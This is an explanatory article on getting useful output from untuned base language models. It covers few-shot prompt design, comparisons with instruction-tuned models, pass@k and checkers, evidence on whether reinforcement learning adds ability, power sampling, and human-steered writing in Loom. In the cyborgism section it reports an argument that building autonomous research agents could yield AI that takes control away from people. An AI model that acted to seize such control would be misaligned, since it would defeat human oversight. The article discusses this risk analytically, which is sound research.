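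A person usually writes the solutions, but for a yes-or-no instruction, such as "Is this incident serious?", the model can label its own examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes a "bootstrapped" method that labels a set of cases, puts them in the prompt as examples, labels the cases again, and repeats. The user then reads the answer from the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", without sampling. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared simple methods like this with a more elaborate search for labels that fit together. The bootstrapped labels were about as accurate as those from the search and took much less computation. But a model can't discover a standard that only the manager knows. Anthropic gives the example of someone who prefers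 poems about the sun, a preference the search method can't find.

Every report in the register has the same headings in the same order, and the headings describe what goes under them. In an example from *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), models that had to name a given country's capital often scored close to zero when the heading for the answer was "Label:", and considerably higher when it was "Capital:". The register also ends with "1.", which takes the model past the opening words, where Lin and colleagues found most of the disagreement. There should be no space after "1.", because in most models a word's token includes the space before it, so a prompt that ends in a space gives the model a sequence it rarely saw in training.

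The fourth step is to set a stopping string, a piece of text at which the software ends generation. Here it is the row of equals signs. Without it, the model would go on to generate a made-up Report 4, because that comes next in a register. A line break followed by "4." is a useful second stopping string because it prevents a fourth point.

The user then chooses the sampling settings. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, most settings gave similar scores when the prompt contained three examples. The exception was temperature 1 with no limit on improbable tokens, so it is sensible to lower the temperature a little or set a limit. Without examples, the settings mattered much more. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with three, so some of what people credit to prompts is due to the sampling. These runs also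 used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The manager should leave it off, because a summary has to repeat names and figures from the report.

The last step is to discard failures. A short script can reject any sample that doesn't have exactly three points or that contains a number not found in the report. A person then reads the remaining samples. Drawing more samples provides more to choose from, and the next section covers how much this can improve the results.

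### Prompted base models against tuned ones

OpenAI tested an early version of this method when it compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT. Two researchers each spent an hour writing their two best few-shot openings for GPT-3, and the team used the one that scored highest with its reward model. Paid contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the chosen opening 71% of the time. The comparison favoured InstructGPT because the test requests came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models. The team also used the same opening for every task, from brainstorming to summaries, and a prompt written for a single task might have done better.

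Ouyang and colleagues also found that GPT-3 with a good prompt did about as well as versions they had instruction-tuned on around a million examples from public datasets. But the prompted model did worse than a version tuned on about 13,000 requests and responses that were closer to what customers wanted.

Interest in prompting revived in 2023, when Meta published the Llama 2 base models. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) searched a collection of examples for those most similar to each new request and put about nine of them in the prompt. This raised the untuned model's win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 sevenfold. Lin and colleagues then showed that the search was unnecessary. Their method, URIAL, uses the same three examples for every request, placed after a general description of a helpful and honest assistant. Each example answer opens with a friendly response to the question,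 gives detailed numbered points where they suit the question, and ends with a short summary.

In a test of URIAL on 1,000 requests, OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity. On Llama-2-7B, a bare template averaged 2.90, ordinary examples 3.18, retrieved examples 3.72 and URIAL 4.33, compared with 4.47 for Meta's tuned version. On two stronger base models, URIAL beat the official tuned version, by 4.63 to 4.44 on Mistral-7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 on Llama-2-70B. The grades may partly reflect presentation, though. URIAL's answers were more than twice as long as those from ordinary examples, and the judges could easily have mistaken a polished, orderly answer for a more accurate one.

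Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' requests, and added newer models. One was the base version of GPT-4. Each request has a follow-up, and these are five of the nine pairs they report:

| Model | Base with URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | Base with URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
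| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base model scored higher than the tuned model on the first answer in only two pairs, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. Tuned versions seem to have improved faster than prompted base models. From version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B, the tuned model's first-answer score rose from 7.31 to 8.06, while the base model's score with URIAL fell from 7.49 to 6.99. GPT-4's base version scored below Mixtral's, which is odd because GPT-4 was surely the stronger model. The prompt probably failed to bring out GPT-4's full ability on this test.

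Scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, even in models whose context windows had room for more than 200. Choosing the best fourth example from 100 candidates raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score for first answers from 6.95 to 7.61, still short of its tuned version's 8.27. Because the example was chosen for its effect on MT-Bench scores, some of that gain may not carry over to other requests. Instruction tuning on the same small number of examples scored about the same as prompting for first answers and much higher for follow-ups.

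Tests from 2025 and 2026 are narrower and don't overturn this picture. *RIDE* (2025) reports that an improved set of examples let the base model, again Mistral-7B-v0.1, beat its tuned version on all three datasets tried, but that tuned version is easy to beat. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B identical prompts for Banking77, a test that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. With one to five examples per category, the base model did little better than chance. It improved somewhat between 50 and 70 examples per category (thousands in total) but was still far behind the tuned version.

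Base models can do as well as tuned ones when the task is already a piece of text to complete. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared base and tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on two grammatical choices. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", but the tuned models were clearly better at choosing between "is" and "are".

The most useful comparison for the cold store would be on constraints such as "exactly three points", which the standard benchmark IFEval checks automatically. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) gives no IFEval score for untuned base models, on the grounds that they have no chat template, although a plain-text prompt like the register could have produced a score. After RL on such constraints, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2%, so RL is clearly a good way to teach this skill. It remains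 unclear how much of the skill a careful prompt could bring out.

### How prompting fails

The most visible failure is that the model keeps writing after it has answered. In Ouyang and colleagues' paper, GPT-3 responds to a question about why one should eat socks after meditating, then adds a new question about "the awakened mind" and answers that too. A stopping string removes the extra text, but it can also hide a worse problem. Chan and colleagues have seen base models answer "C" to a multiple-choice question and then ask whether the answer above is true or false. The model had written "C" only as material for the next question, and a user who cut the text after the first letter would not know that.

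The sock answer also shows how a base model can imitate a poor writer. The model wrote that a person who eats socks tastes "the essence of enlightenment", which is a reasonable prediction of how some websites would answer the question. In the register, the same failure would look like a vague or careless summary following vague or careless examples. Asking for a better summary in the heading may help a little, but better examples are more reliable. When Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL's general rules separately from its examples, the rules made no clear difference to the scores.

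That finding matters for constraints too, because some are much easier to demonstrate than others. Suppose that one in ten managers' summaries would have exactly three points anyway. Two examples with three points each would then occur by chance only 1% of the time, so they are strong evidence of a rule. Now suppose the manager wants no employee named, and 70% of summaries name nobody anyway. Two examples without names would occur by chance 49% of the time, so they give the model little evidence of a rule. When the model misses the rule, its summary may look perfect but name the night-shift electrician. An example helps more if the report names someone prominently and its summary says "a contractor" instead.

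The output can also include facts that aren't in the input. In closed tasks such as summarising, where everything in the output should come from the input, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Some of these facts may come from the examples in the prompt, so 600 kg of fish from Report 1 could turn up in the summary of Report 3. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and applying the rule in the prompt gives another. About a third of the 17 models tested tended to give the copied answer.

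A base model drifts over several turns, as the follow-up scores in the table show, and adding more single-turn examples lowered those scores further. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because the prompt contains only conversations that end after one answer. When they extended URIAL's examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. It is often easier to avoid the second turn. If the manager wants the second point shortened, a new document with the headings "Summary" and "Shorter version", and examples of both, should work better than a conversation.

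Base models are also sensitive to small flaws in a prompt, and the effects are hard to predict. Liu and colleagues tried four prompts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat template, 23.8% with four solved examples and 0.0% with the template that had helped DeepSeek's model. A model pretrained on many bare questions followed by answers may do best with a bare question, so it makes sense to try that first, even on a model labelled "base".

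False statements in the prompt are another hazard. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models, with the clear exception of Qwen3-8B, were generally at least as likely as their tuned versions to go along with a stated belief that contradicted what they had learned in training. This tendency is useful for the cold store, where the report should override general knowledge, but in a prompt for answering factual questions, one wrong example can seriously reduce accuracy.

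### Which instructions work, and what they cost

Prompting works best when a few examples can demonstrate the instruction, the input is short and the task needs only one response. Suitable tasks include summarising, rewriting in a given style, extracting names and dates from a text and sorting items into a few categories. Prohibitions, unusual combinations of constraints and long conversations are harder. Lin and colleagues think that tuning may still be necessary for code, mathematics and agents.

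Instructions that require a valid inference are the least safe to give a base model. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models thousands of prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and matching ones in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." Most of the models usually completed the first kind with "Sam made dinner", which follows, and the second with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't. A manager who asked for the cause of the freezer failure could get an equally fluent answer that makes the second kind of inference, so the register asks only for facts stated in the report.

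The extra computing cost is modest. The URIAL prompt takes 543 tokens with one example, 1,011 with three and 2,026 with eight. The cold store needs a longer prompt because each example contains a whole report. With 900-token reports, the register comes to about 2,900 tokens, roughly three times as many as the instruction and report alone. At the $2 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for davinci-002, a thousand summaries would cost about $6 instead of $2, before counting any discarded samples. Because the examples are the same every time, software can also store the computation for them and reuse it. People's time probably costs more, since someone has to write the examples and test them on each new model.

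Input length is a harder limit, because the examples have to be about as long as the real input. Trinity-Large-TrueBase, one of the least contaminated large base models, handles only about 8,000 tokens. That is enough for seven examples if the reports are 900 tokens long, but if they are 5,000 tokens long, not even one example fits alongside the real report.

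## Getting correct answers by drawing many samples

The cold-store manager's script threw away summaries with the wrong number of points, so the manager could keep drawing samples until one passed. The same approach can work in mathematics and programming, where a base model may get a hard problem right only once in twenty attempts. Whether it works depends on how often the model produces right answers and whether anyone can identify them.

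### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice nobody knows $p$, and drawing just $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard remedy. They draw a larger number of answers, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

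$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers, out of the $n$ drawn, that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, and $k = 3$, there are 120 possible sets and 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 53%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 49%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

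Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of answering each problem in a test correctly, while a tuned model has a 90% chance on 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Answers drawn per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The tuned model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at 32 samples. The base model's 96% chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 samples is hard to use, though, because only about three of the 64 answers are right. Someone who picks one at random is right 5% of the time, the same as if they had drawn a single answer.

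### Votes and checkers

Majority voting is the simplest way to choose: software draws many answers and returns the most common final result. This works well when the wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will nearly always win with 64 samples. But if the right answer comes up only 5% of the time and a common mistake leads to the same wrong answer 10% of the time, voting tends to choose the mistake, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. So voting seldom selects the rare correct answers that raise pass@64. It also needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers, whereas two good summaries of a freezer failure will hardly ever match word for word.

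An automatic checker can pick out rare successes. Examples are a set of tests for a program and a proof checker for formal mathematics. A perfect checker makes the whole of pass@k usable. For a checker that accepts every right answer but also a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 5% and $f$ at 1%, 84% of accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, with $p$ at 0.1%, only 9% are. Drawing more samples doesn't improve these percentages, because the numbers of right and wrong accepted answers both grow in proportion to the number of samples.

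*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and checkers are most valuable on problems that are rarely solved. That is true only if the checker is very strict, and few kinds of work have such a checker. The manager's script can confirm that a summary has three points and contains no invented figures, but it can't check whether the points are the important ones. A person can, but the time this takes counts heavily in any comparison with a tuned assistant.

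Another difficulty for anyone hoping to avoid RL is that many-sample methods compete with it on tasks with strict checkers. RL works best on these tasks because a developer can use the same checker as the reward.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue and colleagues found that real models behave somewhat like the ones in the table. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to RL on checkable mathematics. The RL-trained versions were ahead at $k = 1$ on all six benchmarks. With tens or hundreds of samples, the base models caught up and then passed them. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least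 once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

They conclude that RL draws out solutions the base model could already produce, and even narrows the range of problems it can solve. In a separate experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B for different lengths of time:

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
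| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

RL training brings a large, early gain at pass@1 and, at first, a small loss at pass@256. After 150 steps, the RL-trained model is one point ahead of the base model at pass@256 on MATH500. Three of the six RL algorithms tested also slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems. The table is therefore better evidence that RL adds little coverage than that RL always reduces it.

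The way RL learns explains much of this. In the usual algorithm, GRPO, the model draws a group of answers to each problem, often eight. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight answers are wrong, they all score the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 66% of the time when the model's success rate is 5%, and 99% of the time when it is 0.1%.

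Training can also continue for too long on problems that the model can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that a model that solves a problem one time in eight already has a pass@256 of practically 100% on it. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it keeps shifting probability from rarer solutions to the ones the model already produces most often. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

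Some newer evidence also supports the view that RL mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved only after RL when it always chose the most probable token. With sampling, the model before RL solved all 29 within 64 samples. Short RL training mostly improved the format of its answers, although longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed the distribution of outputs but left the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

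But RL can also produce abilities that sampling would not reach in practice. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. RL with an all-or-nothing reward failed because there were no successes to reinforce. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, for about 100 steps, before returning to the strict reward. The model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 more steps, then improved abruptly and eventually solved all of them. In a related set of tasks, such training carried over to harder puzzles and new combinations of skills, but poorly to puzzles that needed a different kind of solution. The starting model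 was already tuned, so this is evidence about what RL can add, not a direct comparison with a base model.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses the puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with the longer puzzles built on it. After RL on the rest, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters still learned to use that form. The base model could write such expressions but rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many samples as in training.

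Coverage fell further in the longer RL runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. This counts against the proposal in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) that early training may narrow a model's abilities and prolonged training can widen them. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has few existing successes to lose, so learning to solve hard problems raises pass@k. On mathematics, which the model has already learned much about in pretraining, it learns to solve some hard problems but forgets how to solve some easier ones. However, the paper's most controlled evidence comes from a small image classifier, which is very different from a language model.

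Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used small models (100 million parameters) and artificial word problems so that they could control all of the training. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and RL never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. An answer counted only if its steps were also correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

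RL seems to need something to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve problems with three to five parts after it had seen examples of two-part problems. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports the same pattern in three small models. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time succeeded after a plateau of 40 steps, while one that started at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit for getting closer to the quotation, however, can teach a model to produce it even from a negligible starting probability.

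Help from a stronger model is another way past the barrier. Cai and colleagues raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over their starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. RL alone can't explain the gain, because each of their three rounds began with training on about 20 worked solutions from a teacher model. At least three of their five starting models had also been tuned already.

On present evidence, ordinary RL on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing abilities reliable. RL can also build new abilities when it gives partial credit or uses problems of well-chosen difficulty. Someone who gives up RL therefore mainly loses convenience on familiar problems that have a good checker, but may be unable to solve unfamiliar ones.

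### Power sampling

If RL often just makes a model's more likely solutions even more likely, a sampler might do the same without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduces such a method, called power sampling. It draws whole answers in proportion to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the base model's probability for the entire answer and $\alpha$ is usually 4. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. The method needs no checker and doesn't change the model's parameters, so even the strictest policy permits it.

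Lowering the temperature sounds like the same thing but isn't. It raises the probability of each next token to a power, without regard to where the token leads. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Opening B has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with B has probability 0.06. With a power of 2, opening A gets

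$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 10 \times 0.06^2} \approx 82\%$$

At a temperature of one half, which squares the probabilities of the openings themselves, it gets

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 31\%$$

Low temperature favours B even though the answer starting with A is more than six times as likely as any answer starting with B. In a reasoning problem, B might be a common first step that leads to many different wrong answers.

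Nobody can calculate $p^\alpha$ for every possible answer, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two answers at a time. It works like this:

1. The software extends the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at a temperature of one quarter.
2. It picks a random position anywhere in the text so far and regenerates everything after it, which gives a rival version.
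3. It replaces the current version $x$ with the rival $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then adds the next block.

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of generating the rival from the current version, and the $q$ terms correct for the sampler proposing some texts more often than others. If the rivals came from the base model at temperature 1 and $\alpha$ were 4, the software would accept a rival half as likely as the current version one time in eight. Occasionally accepting a less likely text keeps the software from getting stuck on the first decent answer. With enough repetitions the results would follow $p^\alpha$ exactly, and ten repetitions is a practical compromise.

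Karan and Du compared this with GRPO trained on mathematics problems. They tested single answers on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions):

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
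| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| RL | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling comes close to RL on mathematics and does slightly better on programming. However, much of the improvement comes from low temperature alone, which requires no extra computation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained. On programming, a lead of 4 to 6 points is weak evidence because HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the RL here used no programming problems. The largest reported advantage, almost 60 points on HumanEval, is for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which was already tuned and which RL had made worse at programming.

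Power sampling also keeps more variety than RL. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than the RL-trained model's for every $k$ above 1 and matched the base model's at large $k$.

The method generates about $N T / 4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where $N$ is the number of repetitions per block, $T$ the length of the answer and $B$ the block size. For answers of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500, the multiplier is 8.84. It rises with length, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would require generating about 130 times as many tokens. The repetitions also have to run one after another, whereas ordinary samples can run in parallel. Karan and Du's main comparison doesn't include majority voting over nine ordinary samples, which would generate about the same number of tokens.

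Power sampling is also closely connected to RL. In the earlier formula for penalised RL, setting the reward to the log of the base model's own probability and $c$ to one third gives exactly the base distribution raised to the fourth power. So power sampling aims at the result of an idealised RL run with no outside goal. The resulting weakness is that it makes likely answers likelier whether or not they are right, including popular misconceptions.

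### How far to trust the tests

Most of these results come from Qwen models, which may not be representative of base models in general. Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included mathematics questions joined to answers. Clay and colleagues also discuss an earlier finding that RL with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not those of OLMo 3. A model pretrained on that much mathematics can readily produce many solutions, and both RL and clever sampling can elicit them. A model trained mostly on ordinary web text might have far fewer solutions to elicit.

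Contamination may exaggerate a base model's coverage as well. MATH500 comes from a set of problems published in 2021, and Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so its pretraining may well have included some of the solutions. If the model reproduces a memorised solution in one of 256 samples, pass@256 counts the problem as solved, just as if the model had reasoned its way to the answer. AIME 2025 is safer, since the contest took place after Qwen2.5's release. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53.3% on it at pass@256, against 46.7% after GRPO. This matches the earlier pattern, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference is 16 solved against 14.

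Lucky guesses are a bigger problem at large $k$. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. With 1,024 guesses, the number of samples Yue and colleagues drew on AIME 2024, the chance would be 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model's answers are more varied than those of its RL-trained version, so it probably gets more answers right by luck.

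Yue and colleagues read the working to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. Of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that were easy to guess, and 5 of the 6 hard ones they could judge had a sound solution. These checks are reassuring but small, and even careful readers can miss errors. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later writes 805 for a subtotal that should be 905.

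Yue and colleagues' programming experiments started from models that were already tuned, because RL applied directly to base models was unstable and not very effective for programming. The experiments therefore leave out untuned models, for which programming would have been a good test. Problems with good tests are almost impossible to solve by guessing, so they should show whether a model's correct samples are more than luck. The results on visual problems have the same limitation.

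Chan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all such tests. They compare a base model with medical classifiers trained only to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If these classifiers were worse at predicting the gender of older patients, we could not infer from this how classifiers trained to predict gender would behave. Similarly, a base model's reasoning mistakes are weak evidence about its own limits and even weaker evidence about tuned models.

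A base model's pass@1 is weak evidence of its ability to solve problems, because the model may continue the text instead of attempting an answer. When RL raises the score, part of the gain comes from turning these continuations into attempts. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored better when any answer the model had marked as final could count, wherever it appeared. The base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500 in Yue and colleagues' experiment and 49.8% in Karan and Du's, presumably because the prompts and settings differed. Yue and colleagues also didn't give the base models solved examples, which would probably have helped.

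The objection matters less for a high pass@k, because with a strict checker, a correct program is just as useful whether the model was attempting the task or only producing a likely continuation. But much of this literature calls pass@256 a measure of "reasoning capacity", and the objection does count against that.

The largest remaining gap in the evidence is model size. Most of the 2026 experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *LUMOS* (2026) tests models of up to 32 billion and finds that RL's advantage over supervised training on examples shrinks at that size, which it interprets as a sign that RL in larger models mostly makes sampling more efficient. That test doesn't measure base models at large $k$, and it uses school mathematics, where the RL-trained model already scored about 88%, leaving little room for an advantage to show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is fifty times larger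 than the largest model in any of these studies, and the RL behind current assistants is far more extensive than Chen and colleagues' 140 steps on 7,500 problems. A larger base model can probably reach more solutions by sampling, but longer and more varied RL also has more chances to produce new ones.

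## Working with a human who steers every step

For planning, writing and most research, only a person can check the output, and few people would read 64 finished essays to find the best. It is easier to read a few versions of the next paragraph, keep one and let the model continue from there. *Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposes a research strategy based on this way of working, in which alignment researchers use base models and do all of the steering themselves. The model supplies continuations, while the person sets the goals, remembers what the work is for and decides where it goes next.

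### Why Kees and janus prefer base models

OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more alignment research to automated assistants, with humans mostly overseeing them. Kees and janus object that base models are bad at four things a model needs to stand in for a researcher: pursuing a goal, staying coherent over a long document, keeping track of present facts, and performing reliably. They argue that anyone who adds these abilities is also adding the missing parts of an autonomous agent, which might one day take control away from people. The assistants would also become really useful only when these gaps had nearly closed, at which point dangerous agents would be close too.

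One alternative is to leave the gaps in the base model and let a person fill them, which makes each weakness useful. Because the model's output wanders, it can follow almost any line of thought. Because its only context is the prompt, it can approach a problem fresh, which is hard for someone who has been stuck on it for a month. Because it has no fixed character, it can write as nearly any author or reason from an assumption that everybody knows is false. Its unreliability also matters less to a researcher than to a company with a public chatbot. The company has to worry about the worst answers, but the researcher can discard those and cares mainly about the best ones, as in pass@k with a person as the checker.

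Kees and janus argue that tuning narrows the range of text a model produces and gradually makes the model more goal-directed, so that everything reaches the user through the preferences of a character like ChatGPT. Decent evidence supports the first claim, but for the second they offer only their experience of using tuned and untuned models. They don't consider a system that merely answers questions a safe compromise, because a good one would need nearly all the abilities of an agent.

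The strategic half of this argument is weaker now, because developers have since supplied most of the missing abilities and agents do a good deal of research work. A few researchers who decline to build agents can't delay that by much, so the case for cyborgism depends mostly on whether it produces good work.

### A session in Loom

The main tool is Loom, an interface that shows several continuations of a text at once and keeps them all as a branching tree. It grew out of janus's use of GPT-3, which began in 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use the model. The first continuation was usually much worse than the best GPT-3 could produce in a few more tries, and often several were worth pursuing. AI Dungeon could not store branches, so janus first copied them into linked documents, then wrote a web app that showed up to a dozen continuations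 side by side, and finally built Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3.

Suppose the cold-store manager wants to understand why alarms keep failing at the site. This is an open question, and a summary in three points won't answer it. A session might go like this:

1. The manager writes the opening of a suitable document, perhaps an experienced refrigeration engineer's notes on why alarms get ignored. It is worth taking trouble over this. When janus used GPT-4's base version, it inferred the writer's views much better from several careful paragraphs than from a few lines.
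2. Loom draws several continuations from the end of the text. In janus's reported sessions with GPT-4 base there were four, each 100 tokens (about 75 words) long.
3. The manager reads all four. One repeats the opening, one turns into an advertisement for alarms, and one blames the night staff. The fourth suggests that contractors disconnect alarms because they have to attend every false one without pay. The manager picks that one.
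4. Halfway through, the chosen passage cites a survey that doesn't exist. The manager cuts the text back to the sentence before. janus often branched from the middle of a continuation in this way, at the point where it stopped being good.
5. The manager edits what is left, or adds a few words such as "There is a cheaper explanation, though:" to push the text in a new direction.
6. Loom draws four more continuations from the new end. If they are all poor, the manager can draw again or go back up the tree and try a passage rejected earlier.

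The user can change the settings along the way. In 2023, participants in a cyborgism project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, generated five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and often only one or two a few levels deeper. When a promising branch became dull, they raised the temperature or generated more continuations.

The manager selects text a hundred tokens at a time, and each selection also conditions the model, because every later prediction depends on the text so far. A muddled paragraph left in place is evidence that the author is muddled, so the model will produce more muddled writing.

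### Selection measured in bits

Users of Loom sometimes report how much steering went into a text, measured in bits. Choosing one of $k$ continuations supplies

$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

of selection, so choosing one of four supplies 2 bits. At 100 tokens per choice, a 2,000-token text takes 20 choices and receives 40 bits. That picks out one path from the $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, that a complete tree would contain, although the person reads only 80 passages. The comparison flatters the method a little, since an excellent paragraph can lead to a dead end and the person has to choose before finding out.

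The 40 bits also leave out the person's edits, cuts and prompt, which are a large part of what the person does. Replacing the model's word with one to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 supplies $-\log_2 0.001$, or about 10 bits, so five such edits supply more information than all 20 choices. If a passage has five places where the person could reasonably stop, choosing among them adds another 2.3 bits, and shorter passages mean more choices for the same length of text. The prompt may be the largest omission. A handwritten opening of 150 tokens contains 450 bits if its surprisal under the model averages 3 bits per token, which is a guess.

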